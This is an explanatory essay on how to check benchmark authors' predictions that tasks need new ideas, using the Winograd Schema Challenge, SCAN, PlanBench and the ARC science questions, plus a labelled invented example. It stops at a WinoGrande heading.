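# How reliable are benchmark authors' claims that their tasks need new ideas?

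## What benchmark authors claim and how a claim can be checked

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmark authors usually report that existing systems do badly on the tasks. Many also predict that larger versions of the same systems will fail too, that success will take methods nobody has invented yet, or that a system which passes will have shown some deeper ability. The Winograd Schema Challenge (2012), which tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026), a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, both came with such predictions.

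The accuracy of these predictions also matters to people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities. They sometimes argue that a system is safe because it cannot do a certain task, and that argument holds only while the task remains too hard for AI systems. If benchmark authors have a good record of predicting which tasks will remain too hard, evaluators can rely on their judgement. Checking that record requires knowing what each author claimed and what would have proved the claim wrong.

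### How researchers produce a score

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community adopts as its shared way of comparing methods. It traces the practice to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored contests with common training data and a referee who scored the entries. New benchmarks are published with baselines, which are the scores of existing systems and, often, of people.

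Most of the systems in question are language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers set the parameters by making the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and a grader scores the result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that this score becomes the training signal for every step that led to the answer.

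A trained model's performance also depends on how people use it. The model may write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Longer reasoning uses more test-time compute, which is the computing power used while the model answers rather than during training. The model also runs inside a harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software layer that assembles the model's input text, passes on its requests to use tools, checks its outputs and controls when to retry or stop.

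So a model's baseline score depends on both the model and many choices made by whoever ran the test. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, an independent evaluation group, examined GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions and one of the simplest tests to run. Four popular software libraries each word the questions differently, and their default settings for how random the model's word choices are also differ. One open model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across such settings, a difference that could be due to chance with only 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair real software, changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 11 points and another's by up to 15.

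Human baselines need at least as much care, because a claim that a task is easy for people and hard for machines depends partly on which people were tested. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave 20 of their competition problems to six university students, who scored from 40% to 90%. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if authors report the human score and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has a stricter standard, which requires a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system.

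### Five kinds of claim

The predictions that authors attach to these baselines fall into five kinds.

- A *difficulty claim*: current systems fail the task.
- A *scaling claim*: more of the current method will not solve it.
- A *new-ideas claim*: solving it needs methods that nobody has yet invented.
- A *requirement claim*: solving it requires, and so would show, a particular ability, such as common sense or planning.
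- A *duration claim*: the task will stay unsolved for a stated or implied time.

One paper can contain several of these claims, and one can be false while another is true. If a new method solves a task within a month, that refutes a claim that the task will take years but is consistent with a claim that it needs new ideas. If ten years of steady growth in model size solve it instead, that refutes the new-ideas claim but is consistent with the claim about duration.

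A task that scaling can't solve may still not need new ideas. Suppose that pretraining alone fails a task at any affordable model size, that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning passes it, and that both techniques were published years before the benchmark. Then the scaling claim was true, but the new-ideas claim was false, because solving the task only required combining two known techniques. Evidence for a scaling claim typically concerns one method, such as a curve that rises too slowly as models grow. A new-ideas claim concerns every published method and every combination of them, and any baseline table covers only a small fraction of these.

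Requirement claims need different evidence, because a score alone cannot settle them. They depend on construct validity, which is whether a high score shows the ability that the authors name. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, explains that a high score on an intelligence test shows that a model is in some sense intelligent if the test is valid; otherwise, the score may be irrelevant or misleading. Raji and colleagues doubt that the broadest versions of such claims can ever hold. They argue that a finite dataset assembled from available material, such as ImageNet's labelled photographs or GLUE's language tasks, cannot represent "vision" or "language understanding" in general.

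A low score can mislead as well. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) takes up the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and competence: a system or a person may have an ability and still fail a particular test of it because of how the tester administers the task. If a model fails a benchmark in one answer format and passes in another, the low score reflects the format and doesn't show that the task itself is difficult.

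### Two readings of "scaling"

Whether a scaling claim came true depends on what its author would have accepted as more of the same. The narrow reading goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose experiments covered more than seven orders of magnitude in scale. They found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute. For compute $C$ the error $L$ follows roughly

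$$L \propto C^{-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the remaining error by about 11%. Scaling in this sense means using more compute with the same recipe. Sutskever used the word this way when he told Patel that pretraining was "a particular scaling recipe". He first described the later move to reinforcement learning as a different type of scaling, then said he "wouldn't even call it scaling". He thought it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether finding a whole new way to train models counts as scaling.

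Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017. It says that only a few things matter: raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, training time, an objective that can keep making use of more of these, and enough numerical stability to keep training running. Pretraining and reinforcement learning each provide such an objective. He reported "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training", and said that calls for a new method do not matter very much. On this broad reading, scaling covers nearly any general way of using more computing power to get better results, either during training or while the model answers.

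The narrow and wide readings of "scaling" can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, and if such a model solves a benchmark, scaling has solved it only in the wide sense. On the narrow reading, a claim that a task needs new ideas implies that scaling won't solve it, since more of an existing method can't replace one that hasn't been invented. This doesn't follow on the wide reading, because "scaling" may then include training methods that appeared only after the claim. An author who wrote in 2020 or 2021 that scaling would not be enough most likely meant the narrow sense, so it would be unfair to judge the claim by the wide one. It would be equally wrong for a reader in 2026 to take the same sentence as evidence that today's companies, which scale all of these things at once, will get stuck.

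### How to check a claim

Checking a claim starts with its exact wording, including any hedges, and the date of the first public version. One counterexample does not refute a claim that a task "will likely need" new ideas, but across many such claims, more than half should come true. "In the foreseeable future" has no end date, so the checker has to choose one before looking at the outcome. The hardest hedge to handle is "if trends continue", which Hendrycks and colleagues attached to their prediction about bigger models. If a larger model of the same kind suddenly does well, the trend has not continued, so the claim, taken literally, is not refuted by the very result that would otherwise refute it. The checker should then record both that the conditional statement was not refuted and that the forecast a reader would have taken from it was wrong.

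The checker also has to define "solved" in advance. If authors name a passing score, the checker can use that. Otherwise their human baseline is the natural substitute, though the choice of student matters when students' scores range from 40% to 90%. Saturation is a stricter standard, usually reached later, when top scores are so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates systems. The checker also has to rule out contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the model's training data.

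One run is not enough to check a claim, because scores can vary between runs of an identical setup. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a rerun of 15 customer-service tasks with the same model and harness, in which the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That difference of two tasks could move a system past a human baseline.

The last step is to find out what changed between the claim and the solution. Each of the five possibilities has different implications for the two claims about method.

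| What changed | Scaling claim, narrow reading | Scaling claim, wide reading | New-ideas claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same method | Refutes it | Refutes it | Refutes it |
| A new prompt or harness for the same model | Leaves it open | Refutes it if the gain comes from more test-time compute | Refutes it if the technique was already in print |
| Known training methods on new data | Leaves it open | Refutes it | Refutes it |
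| A general method published after the claim | Leaves it open | Refutes it if the method works by absorbing more compute | Supports it |
| A method built for that benchmark | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Supports it if the method is new, refutes it if the parts are old |

"Leaves it open" appears so often because success by another route does not show what the original method would have done with more resources. Supporting the claim requires scaling up the original method and seeing it fail. Similarly, one solution by old methods refutes a claim that a task needs new ideas, but a solution by new methods only supports it, because an old method might have worked if anyone had tried hard enough. A prompting technique that first appears after the claim and then proves useful on many other tasks belongs in both the row for prompts and the row for later general methods.

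Duration claims can be checked by waiting to see how long the benchmark lasts. The main threat to a difficulty claim is a new prompt or harness. If a model that existed when the benchmark was published passes with better instructions, the authors underestimated that model. A requirement claim is most doubtful when someone passes with a method built for the benchmark, because a system that can do only that test probably lacks the broad ability the test was meant to detect.

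In practice several things change at once, and it is especially hard to tell how much of a higher score comes from the model and how much from the harness. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, another software engineering benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The scores of the six leading models in the standard harness differed by at most 4.9 points. In another case they cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in a more general-purpose one.

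Later measurements suggest the opposite. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models under three harnesses. Accuracy barely changed for two of the models, but the third scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the others. The task explained 32% of the variation in success between runs, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the harness affected results in particular pairings with models, but the direction of the effect differed between models. It also cites a case in which one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% after someone connected it to the benchmark properly, so some apparent differences between harnesses come from how they were installed.

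The large effects that Zhang and colleagues collected come in large part from public leaderboards, where different teams ran different setups. A controlled comparison deserves more trust. A checker should attribute a solution to the harness only if someone has run the same model several times in both the old harness and the new one.

### An invented example

Suppose a team publishes a benchmark named Ferry in March 2023. Each of its 400 questions gives made-up ferry timetables for a group of islands and asks for the earliest possible arrival at one of them. The best language model scores 12%, and a sample of adults averages 91%. The authors write that, if current trends continue, larger language models will not solve Ferry this decade, that progress will require new ideas, and that a system which passes will have shown it can plan. The example contains all five kinds of claim. The checker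 copies the authors' sentences, notes the condition that current trends continue, reads "larger language models" narrowly, and counts Ferry as solved if a system averages at least 91% over five runs.

In June 2025 another group reported a score of 94% with a model no larger than those of 2023. The group wrote a program that generates practice timetables with answers, then trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, using an algorithm published in 2017. On 400 questions, a 94% score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance would not readily explain the margin above the threshold.

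The duration claim has failed. So has the new-ideas claim, because the change was a known training method on new data. On the narrow reading, the scaling claim stays open until the group tests an ordinary pretrained model fifty times as large. That model scores 31%, which gives real support to the view that the authors were right about scale, though they were wrong about what would be needed instead. On Amodei's reading, the reinforcement learning counts as scaling, so they were wrong on both. To assess planning, the checker would test the new model on bus networks or delivery rounds. If its score drops to 20% there, it has learned ferry timetables rather than how to plan in general.

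The verdicts would be different if a programmer had used the best model of March 2023 to translate each question into a network of connections, run a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm on the network, and scored 99%. The new-ideas claim would fail, because Dijkstra's algorithm dates from 1959, more than sixty years earlier. The difficulty claim would also fail if "current systems" includes a model with a few lines of code around it. The requirement claim would be doubtful, since hardly anyone would say that this combination can plan in the sense the authors intended.

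Ferry might answer the June 2025 result by saying that the generator of practice timetables was the new idea. In a sense it was, as nobody had written one before. But the first solution to any benchmark contains something nobody had done before, or the benchmark would have been solved earlier. Even simply training a larger model takes new engineering. If all of that counts as a new idea, no solution could refute the claim that a benchmark needs new ideas, and an author who makes that claim has predicted nothing. Critics can misuse the term in the opposite way, by tracing every new method to an earlier one and saying that it contained nothing new.

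A usable rule has to block both moves. Under one such rule, a method is new only if no publication before the date of the claim describes it well enough for a competent team to carry it out, and new data, new settings and new combinations of published methods don't count. This is hard on authors, because finding the right combination can take years and real insight. The rule can also date a method too late, since companies may use it privately long before anyone publishes it. Authors who think a new combination should count can say so when they make the claim, which makes the claim more likely to be true but much less surprising.

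## Claims argued from what a task seems to require

Some benchmark authors predict that a task will be hard for machines by asking what a person needs to know to do it. If no current system has that knowledge, they conclude that current systems will fail and that any system that succeeds must have acquired it. They can make this argument with no scaling curve and hardly any test results, so they can apply it to systems that nobody has built yet. Its weakness is the assumption that machines have to do the task the way people do.

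### The Winograd schema argument

In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that this rewards deception, since a chatbot can dodge questions with jokes and small talk. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), they proposed replacing the test with multiple-choice questions about pronouns. For example, the machine must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." English speakers say the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase.

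A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. Each has a pronoun that could refer to either of two parties, and the right answer is different in each sentence. The schema is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. In it, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. A test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so guessing scores about 50%.

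Levesque and his co-authors intended the swapped word to defeat statistical shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun, or relies on any other cue that stays the same when the word changes, will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. The swapped word itself could still give the answer away, so the authors rejected pairs in which it did. One rejected sentence was "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text, so the authors replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

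Their argument runs in five steps:

1. People resolve these pronouns with background knowledge, such as the fact that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container too small.
2. Cues that don't depend on the swapped word are useless, because they favour the same answer in both sentences.
3. The swapped word offers no usable statistical cue either. "Give" and "receive" occur in similar contexts, so access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much", provided that nobody has posted the answers online.
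4. Doing better than guessing therefore takes background knowledge and reasoning.
5. So a system that answers as well as people do is, very probably, behaving in a way that we would call thinking in a person.

The third step resembles a scaling claim about data, and the last two steps together form a requirement claim. The authors also claimed that the challenge was far beyond the state of the art, which is a difficulty claim.

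"The Winograd Schema Challenge" was more careful about method than its critics sometimes suggest. It said the most likely path to success was to write knowledge down in a formal language and give a program procedures for reasoning with it, but admitted that this approach faced "tremendous scientific hurdles". If statistical methods worked better, it said, "so be it", and it called the challenge "agnostic about this matter". It added that a system using only statistics, with no world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would go against the spirit of the test. It would be unfair to say the paper predicted that only hand-written knowledge could pass, and its prediction about what a pass would show was firmer.

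Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz made that prediction more ambitious in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2016). They expected that a system with enough knowledge to win their planned contest would support "a wide range of commonsense reasoning", with uses in planning, diagnosis and story understanding.

### From 58% to 90%

The contest took place once, in July 2016. The best entry scored 58% in the first round, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page that shares its title with the 2012 paper. That was too low for a second round. The 58% is not directly comparable with later scores, because the 60 first-round questions were ordinary pronoun problems from literary sources, without matching twins. The organisers had saved the true schemas for the second round. The same system scored 52.8% on the standard collection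 of 273 schema sentences, barely better than guessing.

Progress on those 273 sentences came from language models. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (May 2019), Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues used BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. They hid the pronoun, used BERT to estimate how probable each candidate was in its place, and chose the more probable one. This method scored 61.9%. They then fine-tuned BERT on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in which they had hidden a repeated noun, and on about 1,300 easier pronoun problems that undergraduates had written for an earlier project. This raised the score to 72.5%. Almost all of the gain came from the students' problems, since training on them alone raised the score to 71.4% and training on the Wikipedia sentences alone did not raise it.

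Six months later, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reached 90.1% in *WinoGrande* by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, on their own collection of about 40,000 crowd-written problems in the Winograd style. When they used the students' problems instead, RoBERTa scored 83.1%. So about 12 of the roughly 19 points between 71.4% and 90.1% came with the better pretrained model, and 7 with the larger set of training problems.

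The table adds results that *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collected for models without any such practice.

| Year | Model | Practice on similar problems | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Several small language models combined | None | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | Students' problems and Wikipedia sentences | 72.5% |
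| 2019 | RoBERTa | Students' problems | 83.1% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | About 40,000 crowd-written problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

Whether the November 2019 system's score of 90.1% counts as human-level depends on which human score is used. One earlier study put people at 92.1%, while Sakaguchi and colleagues measured 96.5% by taking the majority answer of three crowd workers. The contest organisers had planned to require at least 90%, or a score within three points of the agreement among human annotators if that was higher. If the human score stands in for that agreement, the system passes using the 92.1% figure, because the threshold stays at 90%, but fails using the 96.5% figure, which raises the threshold to 93.5%. With 273 questions, the system's score also has a standard error of about 1.8 points. These uncertainties make little difference beyond the month in which the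 benchmark counts as solved. The difficulty claim held for seven years, and then systems solved the benchmark within about a year.

GPT-3 is the most direct test of the third step. It has the same general design as GPT-2 but is much larger and was trained on far more text, and it scored almost 18 points higher without training specifically on pronoun problems. A large body of text helped a great deal once a network was large enough to learn from it. Contamination may account for part of the score, because the authors had put their own schemas online years earlier, and their proviso about posted answers no longer held by 2020.

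### What the authors conceded

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three original authors, wrote the retrospective with Kocijan and two others. They concede that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for showing commonsense reasoning, "let alone" intelligence, and credit several people who had warned them.

In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that he expected the prize to attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one narrow type of problem without addressing the general problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, who worked on language technology, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably find a solution. Kocijan was a graduate student when he led the May 2019 work. At the conference where Morgenstern presented the 2012 paper, Craig Boutilier asked whether the authors would be convinced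 of a system's intelligence if it passed the test and did nothing else. Dan Weld argued in 2015 that a narrow test encourages researchers to game it without making real progress.

The retrospective declares all of them correct, which is a little generous to Hofstadter. His description fits the fine-tuned systems of 2019 fairly well, since their developers had trained them specifically on pronoun problems. But those systems worked mostly because of general pretraining, which soon improved performance on many other language tasks. GPT-3's developers did not train it for this test at all. So although a pass proved little, as Hofstadter predicted, the work behind it was not the detour he expected.

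### Which premise failed

The first two steps are sound. People seem to use background knowledge here, and a cue that doesn't depend on the swapped word scores 50% on complete pairs.

Some items broke the authors' own rules because simple word associations could solve them. Other researchers found 37 such items among the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score only 57%. The May 2019 system didn't depend on these items, since it scored 75.7% on them and 72.0% on the others. The 2018 system did depend on them, scoring 83.8% on them and 60.6% on the others.

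The third step failed. In 2012 the authors took statistics to mean counts of how often words occur near each other, and they checked these counts for some schemas with Google searches. The retrospective calls this "much too simple a notion". A language model estimates how likely a word is given the whole sentence. "Big" and "small" may appear near similar words in English generally, but they don't in sentences about putting one thing inside another, and a large enough collection of text contains many such sentences.

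It is harder to say whether the fourth step failed too. Perhaps the models learned some facts about objects and containers from text. In that case background knowledge was necessary, and the authors were wrong to think that a machine couldn't get it that way. They had partly allowed for this by mentioning that statistical methods might gather commonsense knowledge. Or perhaps the models learned patterns of wording that give right answers without anything we should call knowledge.

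The evidence points both ways. In about half of the sentences, the two parties can be swapped, which should reverse the answer. Kocijan and colleagues found that their system handled the swap consistently in only 55% of cases, a low rate for a system that understands who did what to whom. On the other hand, Sakaguchi and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on their pronoun problems also helped it on COPA, a test about causes and effects. It scored 90.6% when trained on the pronoun problems and then on COPA, against 86.4% when trained on COPA alone.

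The fifth step failed for the 2019 systems on either account. The knowledge people use to resolve the trophy sentence also helps them pack a suitcase or follow a story about a removal van, so a person's good score is evidence of those other abilities. A fine-tuned model's score need not be, because the model may be able to use the fact about containers only to resolve pronouns. The retrospective makes this point and attributes the failure to the assumption that a machine must solve a problem by the method people use. The five steps include no argument for that assumption. They describe how people answer, rule out some cruder methods, and treat the human method as the only one left.

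### Whether later models reopen the concession

The concession has two parts, and newer models affect only the second. The first is that passing the test does not establish common sense. This remains true once a system without broad common sense has passed, however capable later systems are. If a model from 2026 has common sense, the evidence has to come from what it does outside the test.

A defender could make a weaker claim, that a pass is good evidence if the model has not practised on pronoun problems. GPT-3 was a discouraging early test of this claim. It scored 88.3% on the Winograd test, yet Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis found in the same year that it often gave nonsensical answers to everyday questions. It also failed on an example from a 1972 thesis about children's stories. The weaker claim may hold up better for current models, but then we would trust the Winograd score because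 of the model's broad abilities, when the test was meant to provide evidence of those abilities.

The other part of the concession concerns language models. In 2022 Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors saw little evidence that such models could consistently reason with common sense, a judgement that is now dated. They proposed harder tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or doing a new task explained in words. General-purpose models now routinely do both. This makes it much more plausible that learning from text, with further training on top, can produce a good deal of commonsense reasoning. It is evidence against their original guess about the most likely path, but it doesn't affect their verdict on their own benchmark.

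### SCAN and the missing rules

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, made a similar argument about combining familiar parts. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". To test whether neural networks can do this, they built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. The vocabulary has only 13 words, so researchers can control which combinations a network sees in training.

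Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, then the standard design for machine translation, on turning commands into sequences of actions. With a random 80% of the commands as training data, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Two other ways of dividing the data were much harder. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 or more, the best score was 20.8%. When the training data included "jump" only by itself but the other verbs in every combination, the best score on new combinations with "jump" was 1.2%. Lake and Baroni concluded that current models could not extract systematic rules from data. They suggested training on many environments with similar rules, or building more structure or memory into the networks, but said it remained to be seen whether either approach would work in general.

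Other researchers soon questioned what the test measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) traced much of the difficulty with longer commands to a single template, as in "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions. Because of that length, the template never occurs in the training data, but it appears in about 80% of the test commands. Lake and Baroni themselves co-wrote a follow-up that criticised the original splits. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic behaviour but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

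In May 2022, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues reported 99.7% on the longer commands (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Without doing any training, they gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 two sets of examples. Eight showed how to break a long command into shorter ones, and 14 showed how to translate short commands into actions. The model translated the shortest piece first, and each answer was added to the prompt for the next piece. The model scored 16.2% with the same 14 translation examples but without the step that breaks commands up, even though it wrote out its reasoning.

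Anyone who had tried only the ordinary prompt would have concluded that large language models fail SCAN about as badly as the networks of 2017, but a few examples in the prompt made the difference between failure and success.

The result is weaker evidence about the ability that Lake and Baroni had in mind, which was discovering the rules from data. People had already worked out how to take the commands apart, and Zhou and colleagues chose examples that covered the meaning of every kind of command. This was feasible because, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out, SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules. One example breaks up "look around right thrice", an instance of the template that the length test withholds from training. Another translates "jump left", whereas the 2017 networks had seen "jump" only on its own. The model did apply the rules reliably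 to commands much longer than its examples, and it was given only 22 examples, compared with 16,990 training commands in the original test.

The claim about difficulty for recurrent networks was correct, but the remedies the authors listed were not obviously the ones that worked. Pretraining on a vast range of text resembles their first suggestion only loosely, since they described training on environments with similar rules, with success in new ones as the explicit objective. The claim about what the task required failed much as it had for the Winograd schemas, because a system passed without part of what the authors wanted to measure.

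### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier tests of planning were too easy to pass from memory. On an everyday task, a model may retrieve a familiar plan from its training text instead of working one out, so they took problems from the field of automated planning. In Blocksworld, the best known of these, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form a required arrangement. One program generates the problems and another checks whether each proposed plan works.

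In one published example, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps: lifting the yellow block, putting it down, picking up the orange block, and stacking it on the red one. GPT-4's plan had six steps because it also unnecessarily moved the red block onto the table. The checker accepted the plan because it reached the goal.

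The benchmark also includes versions of the same problems in which misleading words or random strings replace the usual names. These versions change nearly every word but keep the logic and the answer the same, unlike a Winograd schema, where changing one word reverses the answer. A system that works out its plans should do about as well on them, while one that relies on familiar phrases should do worse. The drop in score is a rough measure of how much the model depends on familiar language.

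PlanBench mainly claimed that language models at the time fell "quite short" at generating plans. Later results supported a stronger view, that scaling in the narrow sense of more of the same would not have been enough. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported that ordinary language models performed as poorly on the renamed blocks as when the benchmark first appeared, despite two years of newer models.

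Then OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports its results on 600 problems of each kind. It solved 97.8% of those with the usual names, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. Earlier models had solved a few percent of the misleading version and none of the random one. These scores are from October 2024, so they are a minimum for what reasoning models can do and a poor guide to their limits.

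o1's accuracy fell about 60 points, from 97.8% on the ordinary problems to 37.3% on the renamed versions. This means that o1 relied heavily on familiar words, and that the ordinary problems alone would have made it seem better at planning than it was. Some of the fall may come from the difficulty of keeping track of random strings, which would slow people down too. Yet 37.3% is hard to explain as memory, because no text on the internet describes how to stack objects with made-up names. o1 could evidently do some planning, but unreliably, and its accuracy dropped quickly as plans got longer.

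These tasks never required an idea that was new to AI as a whole. PlanBench gets its reference plans from a conventional planning program, which searches through possible actions. A language model could pass by translating each problem for such a program, without doing any planning itself, just as a shortest-path algorithm could solve the invented ferry timetables. Valmeekam and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have "innate planning capabilities", and a score can show this only if the rules exclude planning programs from the software that runs the model.

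## Claims that rest on items chosen because current models fail them

Other benchmark authors run current systems on a large supply of candidate material and keep the part that the systems do badly on, rather than starting from what a task seems to require. Some select whole tasks this way, for instance by collecting thirty language tests and dropping those that the best model nearly passes. Others select single questions within one test, which researchers call adversarial filtering. They gather a pool of questions, run one or more models on it, discard the questions the models get right, check that people can answer the rest, and publish what remains.

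The models score low on the published items partly because the authors chose items that the models failed. These scores are therefore weaker evidence about future systems than equally low scores on items chosen without regard to whether models failed them.

### How selection exaggerates difficulty

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 items. A model always gets 600 right, always gets 200 wrong, and has an even chance of guessing each of the other 200 correctly, so its expected score is 70%. The authors run the model once and keep only the items it fails, which are the 200 it always gets wrong and about 100 unlucky guesses. Its score on these 300 items in that run is 0%. When the authors run the same model on them again, it still fails the 200 but guesses about 50 of the other 100 correctly, which raises its score to about 17% even though its ability has not changed.

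If a fraction $w$ of the pool is hopeless for the model, and it guesses on a fraction $g$ with probability $p$ of being right, then

$$\text{rerun score} = \frac{g\,p\,(1-p)}{w + g\,(1-p)}.$$

Repeated runs mostly fix this problem. If the authors keep only items that the model fails three times in a row, about 25 of the guessed items remain along with the 200, and the model scores under 6% on the next run.

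Repeated runs don't help with weaknesses that are particular to one model. A second model might also score 70% on the pool but fail on different items. If its weaknesses were unrelated to the first model's, it would score about 70% on the 300 selected items too. Real models share many weaknesses, so the score would be lower. Still, if the top score rose from 0% to 40%, a reader would think the field had advanced, even though both models score the same on the full pool.

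Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect. Suppose 20 of the 200 hopeless items are hopeless only because the key is wrong. They make up 2% of the pool but nearly 7% of the selected set, so a perfect model would score only about 93%. Scores on a filtered benchmark therefore rise too easily at first and level off too soon.

### The AI2 Reasoning Challenge

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, selected their items with two simple programs. They began with 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams, mostly for children aged 8 to 13. One program put the question and each answer option into a search engine and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. The other chose the option whose words most often appear near the question's words, compared with what chance would predict. The 2,590 questions that both programs got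 wrong became the Challenge Set, and the rest became the Easy Set. (The benchmark's usual abbreviation is ARC, but it has no connection with the ARC-AGI puzzles.)

A question about what a barometer measures is in the Easy Set because many web pages state the answer. The Challenge Set includes a question about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, but "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

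The search program scored 1% on the test portion of the Challenge Set, and 20% after Clark and colleagues gave it a different collection of text. This is a real case like the invented rerun, except that guessing scores 25% on these questions, so the program was still doing worse than chance. Progress on a filtered multiple-choice test should therefore be measured from the guessing rate, not from the score of the system that did the filtering.

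Systems that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. The best of them scored 27%, about what guessing would score. But nearly all of them began by fetching sentences with the same kind of search, and Clark and colleagues acknowledged that this partly explained the low scores. They thought the results suggested a need for better retrieval and for "new methods for combining that information". Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) supported the diagnosis in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, where they found that simple searches returned irrelevant sentences even though the text collection often contained enough to answer the question.

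Later models did far better, but part of their reported progress came from a change in how researchers ran the test. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compared two ways of posing a multiple-choice question. In one, the model sees a single option at a time, and the tester picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the other, the model sees all the options together. Some questions make little sense in the first format. For example, when a question asks which of several things has the greatest mass, nobody can tell whether "puppy" is right without knowing if the alternatives are lizards or elephants.

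| Model | Options one at a time | Options together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B (2023) | 55.6% | 70.2% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 64.2% | 91.3% |

Meta, which makes these models, reported 56.0% for the first and 92.9% for the last, but it apparently changed formats in between. Borchmann found that the change of format raised the older model's score by 15 points and the newer one's by 27. He concludes that the difficulty came mainly from the format. This goes a little too far, since Llama 65B still got three questions in ten wrong when the prompt listed every option.

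The format probably also affected which questions Clark and colleagues selected. Both of their programs scored each option separately, so the programs were likely to fail questions that require comparing options. Borchmann had GPT-4o classify the questions and estimated that 31% of those in the Challenge Set require seeing the other options, compared with 21% in the Easy Set.

The remark about new methods has held up reasonably well. Language models that learn from large amounts of text and answer without a separate search became the standard approach only after the benchmark appeared in March 2018. But the authors had described something different, and the baselines had shown only that one family of search-based systems was inadequate.

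### WinoGrande

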